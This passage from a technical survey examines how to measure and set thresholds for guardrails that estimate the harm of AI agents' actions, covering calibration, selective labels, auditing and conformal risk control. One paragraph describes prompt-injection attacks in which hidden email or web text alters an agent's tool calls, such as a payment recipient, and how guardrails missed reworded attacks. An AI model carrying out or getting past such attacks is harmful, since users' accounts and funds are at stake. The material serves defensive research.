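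(1/n) × sum over neighbouring pairs of (y − p)(y′ − p′).

Two neighbours have almost the same estimate but independent outcomes, so the random parts of their errors average out to zero. This leaves roughly (r(p) − p)², so the result approximates the average squared gap between harm rate and estimate.

The expected value of this measure never exceeds that average and falls below it by at most (V + 1)/n, where V is the total amount by which the gap rises and falls over the whole range of estimates. If the gap switches between 0.2 and −0.2 in 25 cycles, the average squared gap is 0.04. With 10,000 outcomes, the expected value of the rank measure is then at least 0.038, while a measure with ten bins is at most 0.016, wherever the bin edges are. The impossibility result still holds because, for any given sample size, V can be so large that the sample is too small.

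The paper also tests the rank measure on four language models that classify Amazon and Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The rank measure was generally closer to the reference value than the binned estimates were, although using ten bins worked well for two of the models on the Amazon reviews. The reference value was itself a bias-corrected binned estimate from 50,000 reviews, so this comparison is less conclusive than the one on simulated data, where the rank measure also did better.

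For a guardrail with a known threshold, an overall measure like this can be much less sensitive than a simple count of harms. Suppose the estimates within each group of the running example differ very slightly, so that the actions can be ranked. The error in group B then adds about 0.0001 to the rank measure, but chance gives the measure a standard deviation of nearly 0.0003, most of which comes from the 100 actions in group D. The rank measure would need about 220,000 outcomes to have an even chance of detecting the error at the 5% significance level, while counting the harms in group B reveals it with 10,000.

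### How many outcomes rare harms require

Suppose a guardrail allows n actions and none causes harm. If the actual harm rate were r, the probability of seeing no harm would be (1 − r)ⁿ, which is 5% when r is about 3/n. An operator can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. If exactly one action causes harm, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Harm rate to rule out | Outcomes needed if none is harmful | Outcomes needed if one is harmful |
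|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 60 | 95 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 470,000 |

To justify allowing a group of actions, the operator only has to rule out a harm rate as high as the threshold, which may be far above the guardrail's estimate. At a threshold of 0.05, 60 harmless outcomes from group A are enough, although they cannot show whether the estimate of 0.001 is correct. At a threshold of 0.001, the operator needs 3,000 harmless outcomes, and an acceptable guardrail will often fail the test. If the actual rate is 0.0005, half the threshold, 3,000 actions will contain no harm only 22% of the time.

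At a threshold of 0.00001, an agent whose guardrail allows 10,000 actions a day would need 30 days without a single harm. The agent, its tasks and the guardrail would have to stay the same throughout, and the operator would have to notice every harm. Data loss may be discovered only months later, when somebody looks for the file. The bound treats outcomes as independent, so 3,000 deletions on one well-backed-up server are weaker evidence than 3,000 on different servers. It also applies only to the average risk, which can be low even if a small set of actions is much riskier.

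Simulation can replace many of these outcomes if the operator knows what causes the harm. Suppose a deletion loses data only when the backup has failed, and server records show that the backup has failed in at most one deletion in 100. To keep the overall harm rate below 0.00001, the rate among deletions with a failed backup must be below 0.001. The operator could support that by simulating 3,000 of these deletions instead of observing 300,000 real ones. The calculation leaves out any cause of data loss that nobody thought to simulate, such as an agent that deletes the backup too. It is also valid only if the agent proposes the same actions in the simulation as in real work.

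Near misses can help in a similar way. If an agent deletes a folder that somebody needs but a backup restores it, no data is lost, yet the guardrail should probably have refused. Every loss of needed data starts with such a deletion, so the rate of these deletions is an upper bound on the rate of loss, and it is much easier to measure. Estimating the harm rate from it requires knowing what share of these deletions end in a loss, which can't be determined from near misses alone.

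Expert labels work less well for very rare harms because the experts' mistakes can outnumber the real harms. If 3 out of 300,000 actions are harmful, and experts wrongly label one harmless action in 1,000 as harmful, they will produce about 300 false labels, and the harm rate will appear to be about 0.001 instead of 0.00001. Their labels therefore cannot establish a harm rate far below their own error rate, though experts can still check the few cases that look suspicious.

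### Refused actions have no outcome

The operator of a deployed guardrail sees outcomes only for the actions it allows. In the running example, the operator can compare the 33 harms forecast among allowed actions with the number that occurred, but has nothing to compare with the 78 forecast among refused actions. If group B's actual rate is 0.08, the logs will contain 57 harms and the operator will probably investigate. But if group C's actual rate is 0.03, the logs will look exactly as they would for a calibrated guardrail, and the guardrail will keep incurring 120 in regret for every 10,000 actions.

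An operator who relies on the logs will therefore find evidence for refusing more actions but little for refusing fewer. The logs may show that the guardrail overestimates harm among the actions it allows, but the operator would have to assume it does the same above the threshold.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) takes the term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have returned to court. Medicine has an older version, verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983. When doctors choose which patients get the definitive test for a disease partly by their symptoms, estimates of a cheaper test's accuracy can be biased. *Advancing evaluation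 of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the underlying difficulty as having to evaluate a new system with data collected under the system it is meant to improve.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between hidden outcomes and outcomes that never occur after a rejection. If a guardrail blocks a chatbot's answer, the text still exists, so someone can judge whether it was harmful. But if it blocks a deletion, there is no outcome to inspect, and one can only ask what would have happened.

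The same paper fills in missing outcomes with predicted ones. These predictions cannot be the guardrail's own estimates, because the guardrail would then appear perfectly calibrated on refused actions whatever their actual harm rate. A separate model trained on the allowed actions would have to extrapolate to riskier ones. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation may be wrong, and that nobody can assess a model's accuracy on the cases without outcomes.

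*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two assumptions under which observed outcomes are enough. The first is that, among cases with the same recorded information, whether an outcome is missing is unrelated to what the outcome would have been. The second, overlap, is that every kind of case has some chance of having its outcome observed. A guardrail that decides only on its recorded estimate satisfies the first but not the second, because it refuses every action with an estimate of at least t.

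Letting a person overrule some refusals creates overlap but can violate the first assumption. Suppose a reviewer releases 200 of the 300 actions in group C and 2 of them cause harm. The rate among released actions is 1%, but the reviewer probably released the ones that looked safest, using knowledge that the guardrail didn't have. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 0.7%, if none of the other 100 actions would have caused harm, to 34%, if all of them would have. Without further assumptions, the operator can't tell whether the group's rate is above or below 5%.

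Customers with different thresholds can supply some of the missing outcomes. A hobbyist with a threshold of 0.1 allows many actions that a bank with a threshold of 0.01 refuses, so the hobbyist's logs contain outcomes for estimates between the two. Lakkaraju and colleagues evaluated bail decisions similarly, using cases on which judges disagreed. The developer would have to assume that an action with an estimate of 0.05 is equally risky for both customers, which is doubtful if the bank's files are harder to replace.

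### Reviewing or allowing a random share of refusals

The most direct remedy is to select some refused actions at random, so that they represent the rest, and find out whether they would have caused harm. If the operator reviews one refusal in ten, each reviewed refusal counts as ten. With 400 refusals per 10,000 actions, the operator would review 40, and the resulting estimate of the 78 harms would typically be off by more than 20.

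More precise answers require many more reviews. If group C's actual rate is 0.03, an operator needs about 630 reviews for an 80% chance of showing that it is below the 0.05 threshold. The agent proposes only 300 group C actions in every 10,000, so an operator who reviews a tenth of those 300 must wait for 210,000 proposed actions.

Reviewers also have to judge correctly what would have happened. If they recognize every harmful action but label 5% of harmless ones as harmful, group C will appear to have a harm rate of about 0.08, and the guardrail's overestimate will look like an underestimate. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with the same problem in patients whose treatment decisions left their potential for recovery unknown. It keeps ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcomes are certain and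 evaluates the others separately against experts' guesses. A guardrail's operator could likewise report observed and judged harm rates separately, so that reviewers' errors affect only the judged rate.

Evaluators can run refused actions on a copy of the system and observe the results instead of relying on a reviewer's judgment. This takes computing time, and the copy must contain whatever determines the harm. The test can show that a deletion removed the only copy of a file, but not whether anybody would have needed that file.

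The operator could instead allow a few refused actions at random and observe the real outcomes. If group C's estimate of 0.06 is right, allowing one of its actions is worse than refusing it by the equivalent of 0.2 needless refusals, so the expected loss from 630 trials is equivalent to 126 needless refusals. In group D, the expected loss from each trial is equivalent to 11, and the guardrail's decision to refuse is much less likely to be wrong. Trials are therefore worthwhile mainly just above the threshold, and only for harms the operator can tolerate. For catastrophic harm, the operator can use only review and simulation.

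Learning theorists study a related problem called apple tasting. *Online Learning with Feedback Graphs* (2015) describes a person sorting apples who can learn whether an apple is good only by tasting it, and a tasted apple can't be sold. A guardrail can learn whether an action is harmful only by allowing it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) studies when a learner can do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class, even though it sees the correct answer after only one of its two decisions. "Nearly as well" means that the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best rule grows more slowly than the number of cases. Such a learner sometimes has to choose the informative option when the other looks better, so a guardrail that learned this way would allow some actions it expected to be harmful. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes but doesn't ensure that any estimates are calibrated.

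The 2015 paper also describes a "revealing action", which gives full feedback whenever the learner chooses it. Human review of a refusal is much the same. A rough calculation shows how much review is worthwhile. After k reviews, the remaining uncertainty about a harm rate is of the order of 1/√k. If each review costs about as much as a needless refusal, the total cost over T actions is of the order of

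k + T/√k,

which is smallest when k is of the order of T^(2/3). For a million refused actions, that is about 10,000 reviews, or 1%. The calculation assumes that the harm rate stays the same throughout, so an operator whose agent or tasks change would have to keep reviewing.

### Auditing a guardrail that reveals only its decisions

An outside auditor often knows the outcomes of its test actions in advance, including those the guardrail refuses, but may not be able to see the guardrail's probability estimates. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, show how to estimate the ECE without seeing them, provided the auditor can choose the threshold. They submit each test action only once, since submitting it repeatedly at different thresholds would reveal its estimate but multiply the number of queries.

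To apply the method to a guardrail, the auditor would divide the range from 0 to 1 into K equal bins, split the test actions at random into K sets, and submit each set with the threshold at the lower edge of a different bin. For a bin with midpoint a, the auditor would average y − a over the set tested at the bin's lower edge, counting each allowed action as zero, and then subtract the same average for the set tested at the upper edge. The difference estimates the total error among actions whose estimates are inside the bin. The top bin needs no subtraction. The sum of the absolute values of these errors estimates the ECE.

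Plaud and colleagues prove that with N test actions the mean squared error of the result is at most of the order of

K³/N + 1/K²,

if the actual harm rate does not change too abruptly with the estimate. The first term comes from splitting the data among thresholds, and the second from using midpoints and from errors that cancel within a bin. The best K is of the order of N^(1/5). With that choice, halving the typical error takes about 32 times as many test actions, compared with 8 times as many when the auditor can see the estimates.

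The Brier score is easier to estimate. For each action, the auditor draws a threshold s uniformly at random between 0 and 1 and records a penalty of 2(1 − s) if the guardrail allows a harmful action, 2s if it refuses a harmless one, and zero otherwise. The expected average penalty equals the Brier score. Hiding the guardrail's probability estimates from the auditor adds at most 1/(3N) to the variance of this average, where N is the number of actions.

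The researchers tested four open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on true-or-false questions from two standard collections. They set the threshold through a common programming option that makes a chosen answer more or less likely. In 4,000 trial queries, this always gave the decision that the model's hidden probability implied, so they simulated the remaining queries from the recorded probabilities. Their estimates differed by 0.001 to 0.057 from the ECE calculated with full access, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.35. With one query per question, the method beat both asking the model for its confidence and sampling a single answer in six of eight comparisons. Reconstructing the probabilities needed four or five queries per question to become about as accurate.

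None of these models was a guardrail against rare harm, and equal-width bins would work badly for one. With ten bins, groups A, B and C of the running example all fall in the bin from 0 to 0.1. Treating each of their 9,900 actions as having an estimate of 0.05 gives 495 expected harms instead of 51. The calculated ECE would be about 0.045 even though the guardrail is perfectly calibrated. Enough bins would remove this error, but an auditor could use fewer by placing most of the edges at low estimates.

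An auditor who knows how a user weighs missed harms against needless refusals can use a simpler test, without bins or midpoints. The auditor submits the same test actions at thresholds of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, counts the missed harms and needless refusals at each, and uses the user's weights to calculate the total loss. Comparing the totals shows whether another threshold would do better, even though the guardrail's estimates stay hidden. The same comparison works for commercial filters that offer only a few named settings. If the threshold is fixed, the auditor can still compare the guardrail with allowing everything and refusing everything, but can't tell whether a different threshold would be better or whether the guardrail's estimates of harm are right.

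## Adjusting the threshold to allow for miscalibration

An operator who knows that a guardrail's estimates are miscalibrated can leave them unchanged and move the cut-off s away from the threshold t, which still reflects how bad each kind of error is. If the operator knows the actual harm rate r(p) at every estimate p, and r(p) rises with p, the right cut-off is the estimate at which r(p) = t. Perez-Lebel and colleagues proved that this removes all the regret from miscalibration, just as correcting the estimates would. For example, if every estimate is ten times too low and t is 0.05, the cut-off should be 0.005.

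More often, the operator knows only roughly how large the errors are and doesn't know their direction. The operator can then choose the threshold that minimizes the worst regret errors of that size could cause, or leave a safety margin so that no group of allowed actions could have a harm rate above t. The operator can also stop treating the estimates as probabilities and use a sample of harmful actions to find a cut-off that lets few of them through.

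### Minimizing the worst-case regret

Rothblum and Yona compare each cut-off with whichever other cut-off would have done best on the same estimates. They choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret over every possible guardrail and mix of actions, given only a limit on the calibration error. If the maximum calibration error is at most e, and e is below one half, their cut-off is

- 0, if t ≤ e/2
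- 2t − e, if e/2 < t < e
- t, if e ≤ t ≤ 1 − e
- 2t − (1 − e), if 1 − e < t < 1 − e/2
- 1, if t ≥ 1 − e/2.

When t is 0.05, an anticipated error of 0.04 leaves the cut-off at 0.05, and an anticipated error of 0.08 lowers it to 0.02. If the anticipated error is 0.10 or more, the guardrail refuses every action.

The proof first simplifies the worst case. Regret comes only from actions whose estimates lie between the chosen cut-off and the better one. Giving every action whichever of those estimates has the highest regret keeps the maximum error within e and cannot lower the total, so it is enough to consider guardrails that give every action the same estimate. Such a guardrail can go wrong in two ways:

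- The estimate is just below s and the actual rate is s + e. The guardrail allows everything, with a regret of (F + M)(s + e − t) per action.
- The estimate is s and the actual rate is s − e, or zero if e is larger than s. The guardrail refuses everything, with a regret of (F + M)(t − s + e) or (F + M)t, whichever is smaller.

When e is at most t, the two regrets are equal at s = t, and lowering the cut-off would increase the regret from refusing as much as it reduced the regret from allowing. When e is above t, the regret from refusing cannot exceed (F + M)t, or one needless refusal per action. Lowering the cut-off to s = 2t − e reduces the regret from allowing to the same level. With e at 0.08, keeping the cut-off at 0.05 risks a regret of 1.6 per action, and lowering it to 0.02 reduces the worst case to 1. Any lower cut-off, including zero, has the same worst case. The formula gives the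 highest of these cut-offs because it refuses the fewest actions.

If the operator can limit only the ECE, to at most E, the cut-off stays at t when E ≤ t ≤ 1 − E. If t < E, the cut-off is 1 + E − E/t, or zero if that is negative. If t > 1 − E, it is Et/(1 − t), or 1 if that is larger. At t = 0.05, the cut-off doesn't move until E passes 0.05, and it reaches zero when E is about 0.053. The drop is sudden because the ECE is an average, so all the error can fall on a few actions. In the worst case for allowing actions, a share E/(1 − s) of them have estimates just below the cut-off s and are all harmful. When s is small, lowering it barely changes that share, so a lower cut-off helps very little until refusing everything becomes the better choice.

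In the running example, a cut-off of 0.02 makes the guardrail refuse group B, the 600 actions estimated at 0.04. This reduces the total loss by 360 if B's actual harm rate is 0.08, but increases it by 120 if the estimate is right. An operator who thought these were the only two possibilities should lower the cut-off if the chance of the higher rate is above one in four, because B's expected harm rate is then above 0.05. The worst-case rule doesn't use such probabilities, so it suits an operator who has no idea how likely the errors are but is wasteful for one who does.

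### The brain-injury data

Rothblum and Yona tested the rule on 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injury from two trials of the drug tirilazad. They fitted a logistic regression to predict death within six months, which occurred in 23% of the patients. The model was well calibrated overall, so a more cautious cut-off had little to correct. Over 100 random splits of the data, the cut-off based on the actual ECE slightly increased net benefit, but the one based on the actual maximum error often did worse than leaving t unchanged. The largest errors were among the few patients with high predicted risks, but adjusting for them meant treating everyone at low thresholds, where the model had been useful.

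Adjusting the cut-off helped more when the model was worse. The researchers trained the model on between 20% and 80% of the data and assumed an ECE of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. With little training data, the adjusted cut-off prevented some of the loss from miscalibration, but with more data, assuming a large ECE greatly reduced net benefit. These results average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 with equal weight, so we can infer little from them about a threshold of 0.05 in particular.

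They also trained a model without data on which patients had hypoxia, a lack of oxygen, before or at admission. The model was much less well calibrated for those patients, and at some thresholds using it was worse than having no model. Assuming an ECE of 0.2 practically eliminated that harm. But under that assumption the rule treats everyone when t is below about 0.17, so at low thresholds it avoids the model's errors by not using the model. A hospital would also have needed to know in advance that the error might be that large.

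The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, choose the prediction model and the threshold together, and measure regret against a planner who knows the true probabilities. In their calculations, patients differ in one attribute with four possible values. When risk could vary in any way across those values, models of the wrong form left a large worst-case regret. But when risk could only rise with the attribute, a well-chosen threshold often brought worst-case regret close to zero, even with such a model. A guardrail's operator should likewise expect adjusting the threshold to help more if riskier actions reliably get higher estimates.

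### Leaving a safety margin

As explained earlier, if no estimate is off by more than e, every estimate below t − e has an actual harm rate below t. A cautious operator can therefore move the cut-off to t − e, which means refusing everything once e reaches t. At t = 0.05, this rule and the worst-case-regret rule give very different cut-offs:

| Largest anticipated error | Cut-off that minimizes worst-case regret | Cut-off with a safety margin |
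|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0 |

The safety margin and the regret rule differ because the safety margin doesn't count needless refusals. With an error limit of 0.04, group B's actual rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.08. Allowing B has a regret of 0.6 per action if the rate is 0.08, while refusing it has a regret of 1 if the rate is 0. The regret rule therefore allows B, but the safety margin refuses it because the rate could be above the threshold. With an error limit of 0.08, however, the regret rule would allow an action estimated at 0.019 even though the actual rate for such actions could be 0.099, almost twice the threshold.

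The appropriate rule depends on where t came from. If the operator calculated t from F and M, it already accounts for needless refusals, and adding a margin gives missed harms more weight than the operator assigned them. If t is a limit on acceptable risk, such as one set by a regulator, avoiding needless refusals does not excuse an operator who may be exceeding it.

The margin can cause large losses even when the estimates are right. In the running example, an error limit of 0.02 or 0.04 makes the guardrail refuse B, a loss of 120. A limit of 0.05 makes it refuse everything, a loss of 8,940. Much of this loss comes from stating the error as a difference between the estimated and actual rates. An operator may have good evidence that group A's actual rate is at most ten times its estimate of 0.001, but not that all the guardrail's estimates are within 0.05 of the actual rates. If every actual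 rate is at most k times the estimate, a cut-off of t/k gives the same protection, and the guardrail never refuses everything merely because t is low. With k = 10, the cut-off is 0.005, and the guardrail still allows group A.

### Capping the share of harms missed

Both rules so far require a limit on the calibration error, which is hard to establish for rare harms. The operator can instead decide what share α of harmful actions the guardrail may miss and choose the threshold from data. To do this, the operator collects n harmful actions that were not used to build the guardrail and records the harm probability it estimates for each.

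Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a general method for setting such a cut-off. For a guardrail, let k be the number of the n harmful actions with estimates below s. The method picks the highest s for which

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The probability of missing the next harmful action is then at most α if the actions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If we add that action to the sample, we can take the highest cut-off that misses at most a share α of all n + 1 actions. The new action is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so this cut-off misses it with probability at most α. The formula's cut-off is never higher, because the formula counts the new action as missed, so the same limit applies. A 5% cap requires at least 19 harmful examples. With fewer, the guardrail has to refuse everything.

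This probability is an average over the samples the operator might have collected. With 99 harmful examples and a cap of 5%, the formula allows four misses. The guardrail will then miss 5% of future harmful actions on average, but in about 44% of samples the cut-off will be high enough for it to miss more than 5%. In one of the paper's experiments, a program had to find polyp pixels in medical images while missing at most 10% of them. Over 1,000 random splits it missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it exceeded the cap in many of the splits.

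Neyman–Pearson classification can limit how often that happens. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, first simulated choosing a cut-off that meets the cap on the sample. About half of the resulting classifiers exceeded the cap on new cases. Their own algorithm bounds the risk of this. If a cut-off misses k of the n harmful examples, the probability that its true miss rate is above the cap α is no greater than the probability of k or fewer successes in n trials, each with success probability α. The operator picks the highest cut-off for which this bound is at most, say, 5%. A 5% cap then requires at least 59 harmful examples, and with 99 it permits only one miss instead of four. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) calls the two kinds of guarantee control in expectation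 and control in probability. Control in probability is more useful to an operator who will set the cut-off once and then rely on it for a year.

Neither method requires calibration. Dividing every estimate by ten would divide the cut-off by ten and leave the decisions unchanged. The guarantee holds even if the estimates are useless, although the guardrail would then have to refuse nearly everything to meet a low cap. Both methods do require future harmful actions to resemble those in the sample.

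### What a cap leaves out

A cap on missed harms takes no account of what the refusals cost. In the calibrated running example, the possible cut-offs give the following results:

| Cut-off | Refused | Harms missed | Share of harms missed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | D | 51 | 46% | 1,009 |
| 0.05 | C, D | 33 | 30% | 949 |
| 0.02 | B, C, D | 9 | 8% | 1,069 |
| 0 | everything | 0 | 0% | 9,889 |

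A cap of 30% leads to the best decisions, a cap of 10% adds 120 to the total loss, and a cap of 5% makes the guardrail refuse all 10,000 actions. The best cap can't be worked out from the losses alone, because it also depends on how common harm is. If harmful actions became ten times rarer but otherwise looked the same, the same cut-off would still meet the cap. But only about 0.4% of group B would be harmful, and refusing that group to meet a 10% cap would be much harder to justify.

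The operator also can no longer read an estimate as a probability. A cut-off of 0.02 chosen this way doesn't mean that allowed actions cause harm less than 2% of the time. The operator can't forecast the number of missed harms either, without knowing how many harmful actions the agent will propose. With a 10% cap, the guardrail misses at most about 11 of 111 harmful actions, or 100 of 1,000.

Harmful examples are also hard to find, because the sample must include harmful actions that the guardrail would refuse, and refused actions have no outcomes. The logs in the running example contain only the 9 harms from group A and the 24 from group B. Group A accounts for 27% of those but only 8% of all harms, so an operator who used the logs to set a 10% cap would refuse everything. This error is at least on the cautious side. Experts can write harmful test cases to avoid it, but these may be easier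 to recognize than an agent's real mistakes.

For very low caps on the missed rate, there may never be enough examples. In *Extreme Binary Classification*, Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026) consider missed rates well below 1/n. At these rates, the Neyman–Pearson method can only put the cut-off at the lowest estimate that any harmful example received, and its guarantee becomes empty. Their method lowers the cut-off further, by a margin calculated with extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima. It uses the roughly √n harmful examples with the lowest estimates to extrapolate how much lower a future one might fall. The method compared well with existing ones on four real datasets. But its guarantee assumes that the extremes of the distribution follow a particular form and that the approximation improves quickly with more data. Gruffaz et al. call this an optimistic scenario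 because it fails for some common distributions, such as the log-normal. A guardrail that relies on this method replaces an assumption about calibration with one about the harmful actions that look safest, which are the hardest to observe.

### Capped cut-offs in guard models

Several groups applied these methods to AI agents in 2026. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score the risk of each tap or swipe that a phone agent proposes, and set the cut-off by conformal risk control. They limit the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed, rather than the missed-harm rate. In the running example, a 5% limit on this share would let the guardrail allow every action, because only 1.11% of the actions are harmful. They describe a 1% limit as keeping harm to 1% of the actions carried out autonomously, but the share is calculated over all proposed actions,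 including those the guardrail stops. If it stops half of them, 2% of the actions it allows could be harmful.

On 150 harmful phone tasks, 4.37% of steps were harmful with CORA, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent tested without it. However, CORA was much better at intervening on the right steps. On a second benchmark, it recognized 76% of unsafe cases but flagged 54% of safe ones. A guardrail can therefore meet a conformal budget and still prevent little harm or interrupt constantly.

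Limiting the share of *allowed* actions that are harmful would be closer to what many operators want, but the original proof doesn't cover it. The proof assumes a loss that never rises as the guardrail refuses more, and the harm rate among allowed actions can rise if the newly refused ones are safer than the rest. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantees to such losses.

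The average error rate can also be low when the rate for the most dangerous kind of action is high. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes part of an agent's tool call, such as the account that receives a payment. Target fields, such as a recipient or an account, made up about 12% of all fields. If the guardrail may allow corrupted values in 1% of all fields, and all of those are target fields, then about 8% of target fields are corrupted and allowed. In one test with an overall limit of 10%, the actual overall rate was only 2.9%, but the guardrail had allowed every attacked target field.

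They therefore set a separate cut-off for each type of field. With a 1% budget, at most 0.3% of all target fields were both corrupted and allowed for any of the six models tested. Passwords and other credentials were too rare to have their own cut-off, with at most 22 examples in each calibration sample. They were pooled with other high-risk fields, so the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole. The guardrail also blocked a lot of useful work. On recorded runs, agents would have completed 9.9% of their tasks if it rejected every flagged call, compared with 35.1% with no defense. Replacing flagged values with trusted ones where possible raised this to 25.2%.

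A cut-off can fail when future attacks don't resemble the sample used to choose it. In the same experiments, when the attacker's text no longer appeared word for word, a cut-off fixed on the earlier attacks let through corrupted values in 4.8% of all target fields on average and 60% in the worst case, against a budget of 2%. Choosing a new cut-off from the new attacks brought the rate down to 0.04%. But on these attacks the score was worse than chance at telling corrupted targets from sound ones, and the guardrail had to block or alter 84% of harmless fields to stay within budget.

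Some guardrails have no threshold to adjust, because they are general-purpose language models that answer only "block" or "allow". In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) vary the written instructions instead. One of their methods writes 20 versions, tests each on held-out attacks, and keeps those whose missed-attack rate is below the cap with 90% confidence, after correcting for the number of versions tried. It found no acceptable version in four of twelve settings. A second method rewrites the instructions in response to the test results, but limits how much each test reveals so that the guarantee stays valid. It found an acceptable version in all twelve settings.

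Every accepted version stayed within its cap on fresh test data. On a set of attacks hidden in documents, GPT-5.4 mini let through 78% of harmless inputs with a 10% cap, 85% with a 20% cap and 89% with a 30% cap. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying. In a separate test with up to 100 attempts per attack, the strictest instructions still missed at most 7%, while instructions written without a cap missed as many as 80%. Even a 10% cap would be far too loose for a guardrail that is the only protection against a severe harm.

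### Sending uncertain actions to a reviewer

A guardrail that must either allow or refuse every action may be unable to keep both kinds of error low. Rava and Gang (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions*, add a middle zone in which the classifier makes no decision. For a guardrail, their method would use two cut-offs to limit the share of harmful actions that it allows and the share of harmless ones that it refuses, each calculated only over the actions it decides. The method tests many pairs of cut-offs on held-out data and merges the pairs that pass, so that the guardrail decides as many cases as possible. Both limits then hold at once with a chosen probability, whatever the quality of the score.

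They compared this with ordinary Neyman–Pearson classification on the COMPAS data, which record whether criminal defendants reoffended. With a limit of 25%, the ordinary method usually kept the error it controlled below the limit, but the other error was well above it. When indecisions were allowed, both errors were typically below 25%.

In the running example, the guardrail could allow group A, refuse group D and send B and C to a reviewer. It would then allow 9 of the 69 harmful actions it decides itself, or 13%, compared with 30% without a reviewer. It would refuse 0.4% of the harmless ones, compared with 3.3%. But these rates leave out the 900 actions under review, which include 42 harmful ones, and a guardrail could meet almost any limit on these rates by referring nearly everything. So the operator also needs to know how many actions go to review and how often the reviewer is wrong.

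An operator who can estimate the cost of a review can calculate the two cut-offs. Suppose each review costs R and the reviewer is always right. Review then costs less than allowing if the harm rate is above R/M, and less than refusing if it is below 1 − R/F. If a review costs half as much as a needless refusal, the review zone runs from about 0.026 to 0.5. Reviewing B and C costs 450, and the total loss falls from 949 to 661. If the reviewer missed one in ten of the harmful actions, the total loss would be about 741, still below 949.

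Review also changes which calibration errors matter. With a reliable reviewer, the loss stays at 661 even if group B's actual harm rate is 0.08 instead of 0.04, because both rates are inside the review zone. The estimates now have to place actions on the correct side of 0.026 and 0.5, and errors around 0.05 no longer cause wrong decisions. The estimates need to be more accurate at the lower boundary, because if group A's actual rate were 0.04, the guardrail would allow 360 harmful actions without review.

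## Cautious upper bounds on harm instead of calibrated estimates

A safety margin lowers the cut-off by the same amount for every action, however familiar it is. An operator can instead keep the threshold t and compare it with an upper bound on each action's probability of harm. The bound may be close to the best estimate for a routine deletion and far above it for an unfamiliar one. It doesn't have to be calibrated. As long as the bound is never below the true probability, every allowed action has a probability of harm below t.

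Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive a bound of this kind in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They introduce it with the example of a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which, so a vote on whether an action is dangerous may go against that member. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the right member's.

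### From theories to a bound

A theory, in this sense, is a full account of how the data arise, and it gives a probability of harm for every action. The guardrail starts with a prior weight for each theory. It then multiplies each weight by the probability that the theory gave to the data actually observed, and rescales the results to add up to 1. These new weights are the posterior. Suppose three theories about a proposed deletion are left:

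| Theory | Posterior weight | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Backups work | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Backups are a day old | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Backups stopped months ago | 0.02 | 0.60 |

The weighted average, which is the ordinary Bayesian estimate, is 0.0153, so a guardrail that used it would allow the deletion at a threshold of 0.05. This estimate is calibrated if theories turn out to be true as often as their weights imply. The highest of the three probabilities is 0.60, so a guardrail that used it would refuse.

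A guardrail that used the highest harm probability under any conceivable theory would block every action, because someone can always invent a theory under which an action is disastrous. Bengio and colleagues therefore keep only plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least λ times the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the example, a λ of 0.01 keeps all three theories, and the bound is 0.60. A λ of 0.05 drops the third, because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, and the bound falls to 0.03. A λ of 0.1 keeps only the first, and the bound falls to 0.001. This is far below the average of 0.0153, so a bound with a large λ can be less cautious than the plain estimate.

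Theories can also differ on what counts as harm. If one plausible reading of "data loss" includes files that take a day to restore, the bound uses that reading whenever it gives the higher probability.

### The guarantee and its conditions

Let w be the prior weight of the true theory, and let δ be the chance of failure that the operator will accept. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

λ < δw,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is always in the plausible set. The bound is then never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

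The proof tracks 1 divided by the true theory's posterior weight. Because the true theory generates the data, this number does not rise on average, whatever the rival theories are. The paper compares it to a share price that never rises in expectation. Such a share has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its purchase price, because otherwise buying it would be profitable on average. In the same way, the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls below δw is at most δ. While the weight stays above that level, it is also above λ, and since the weights add up to 1, a theory with a weight of at least λ always passes the plausibility test.

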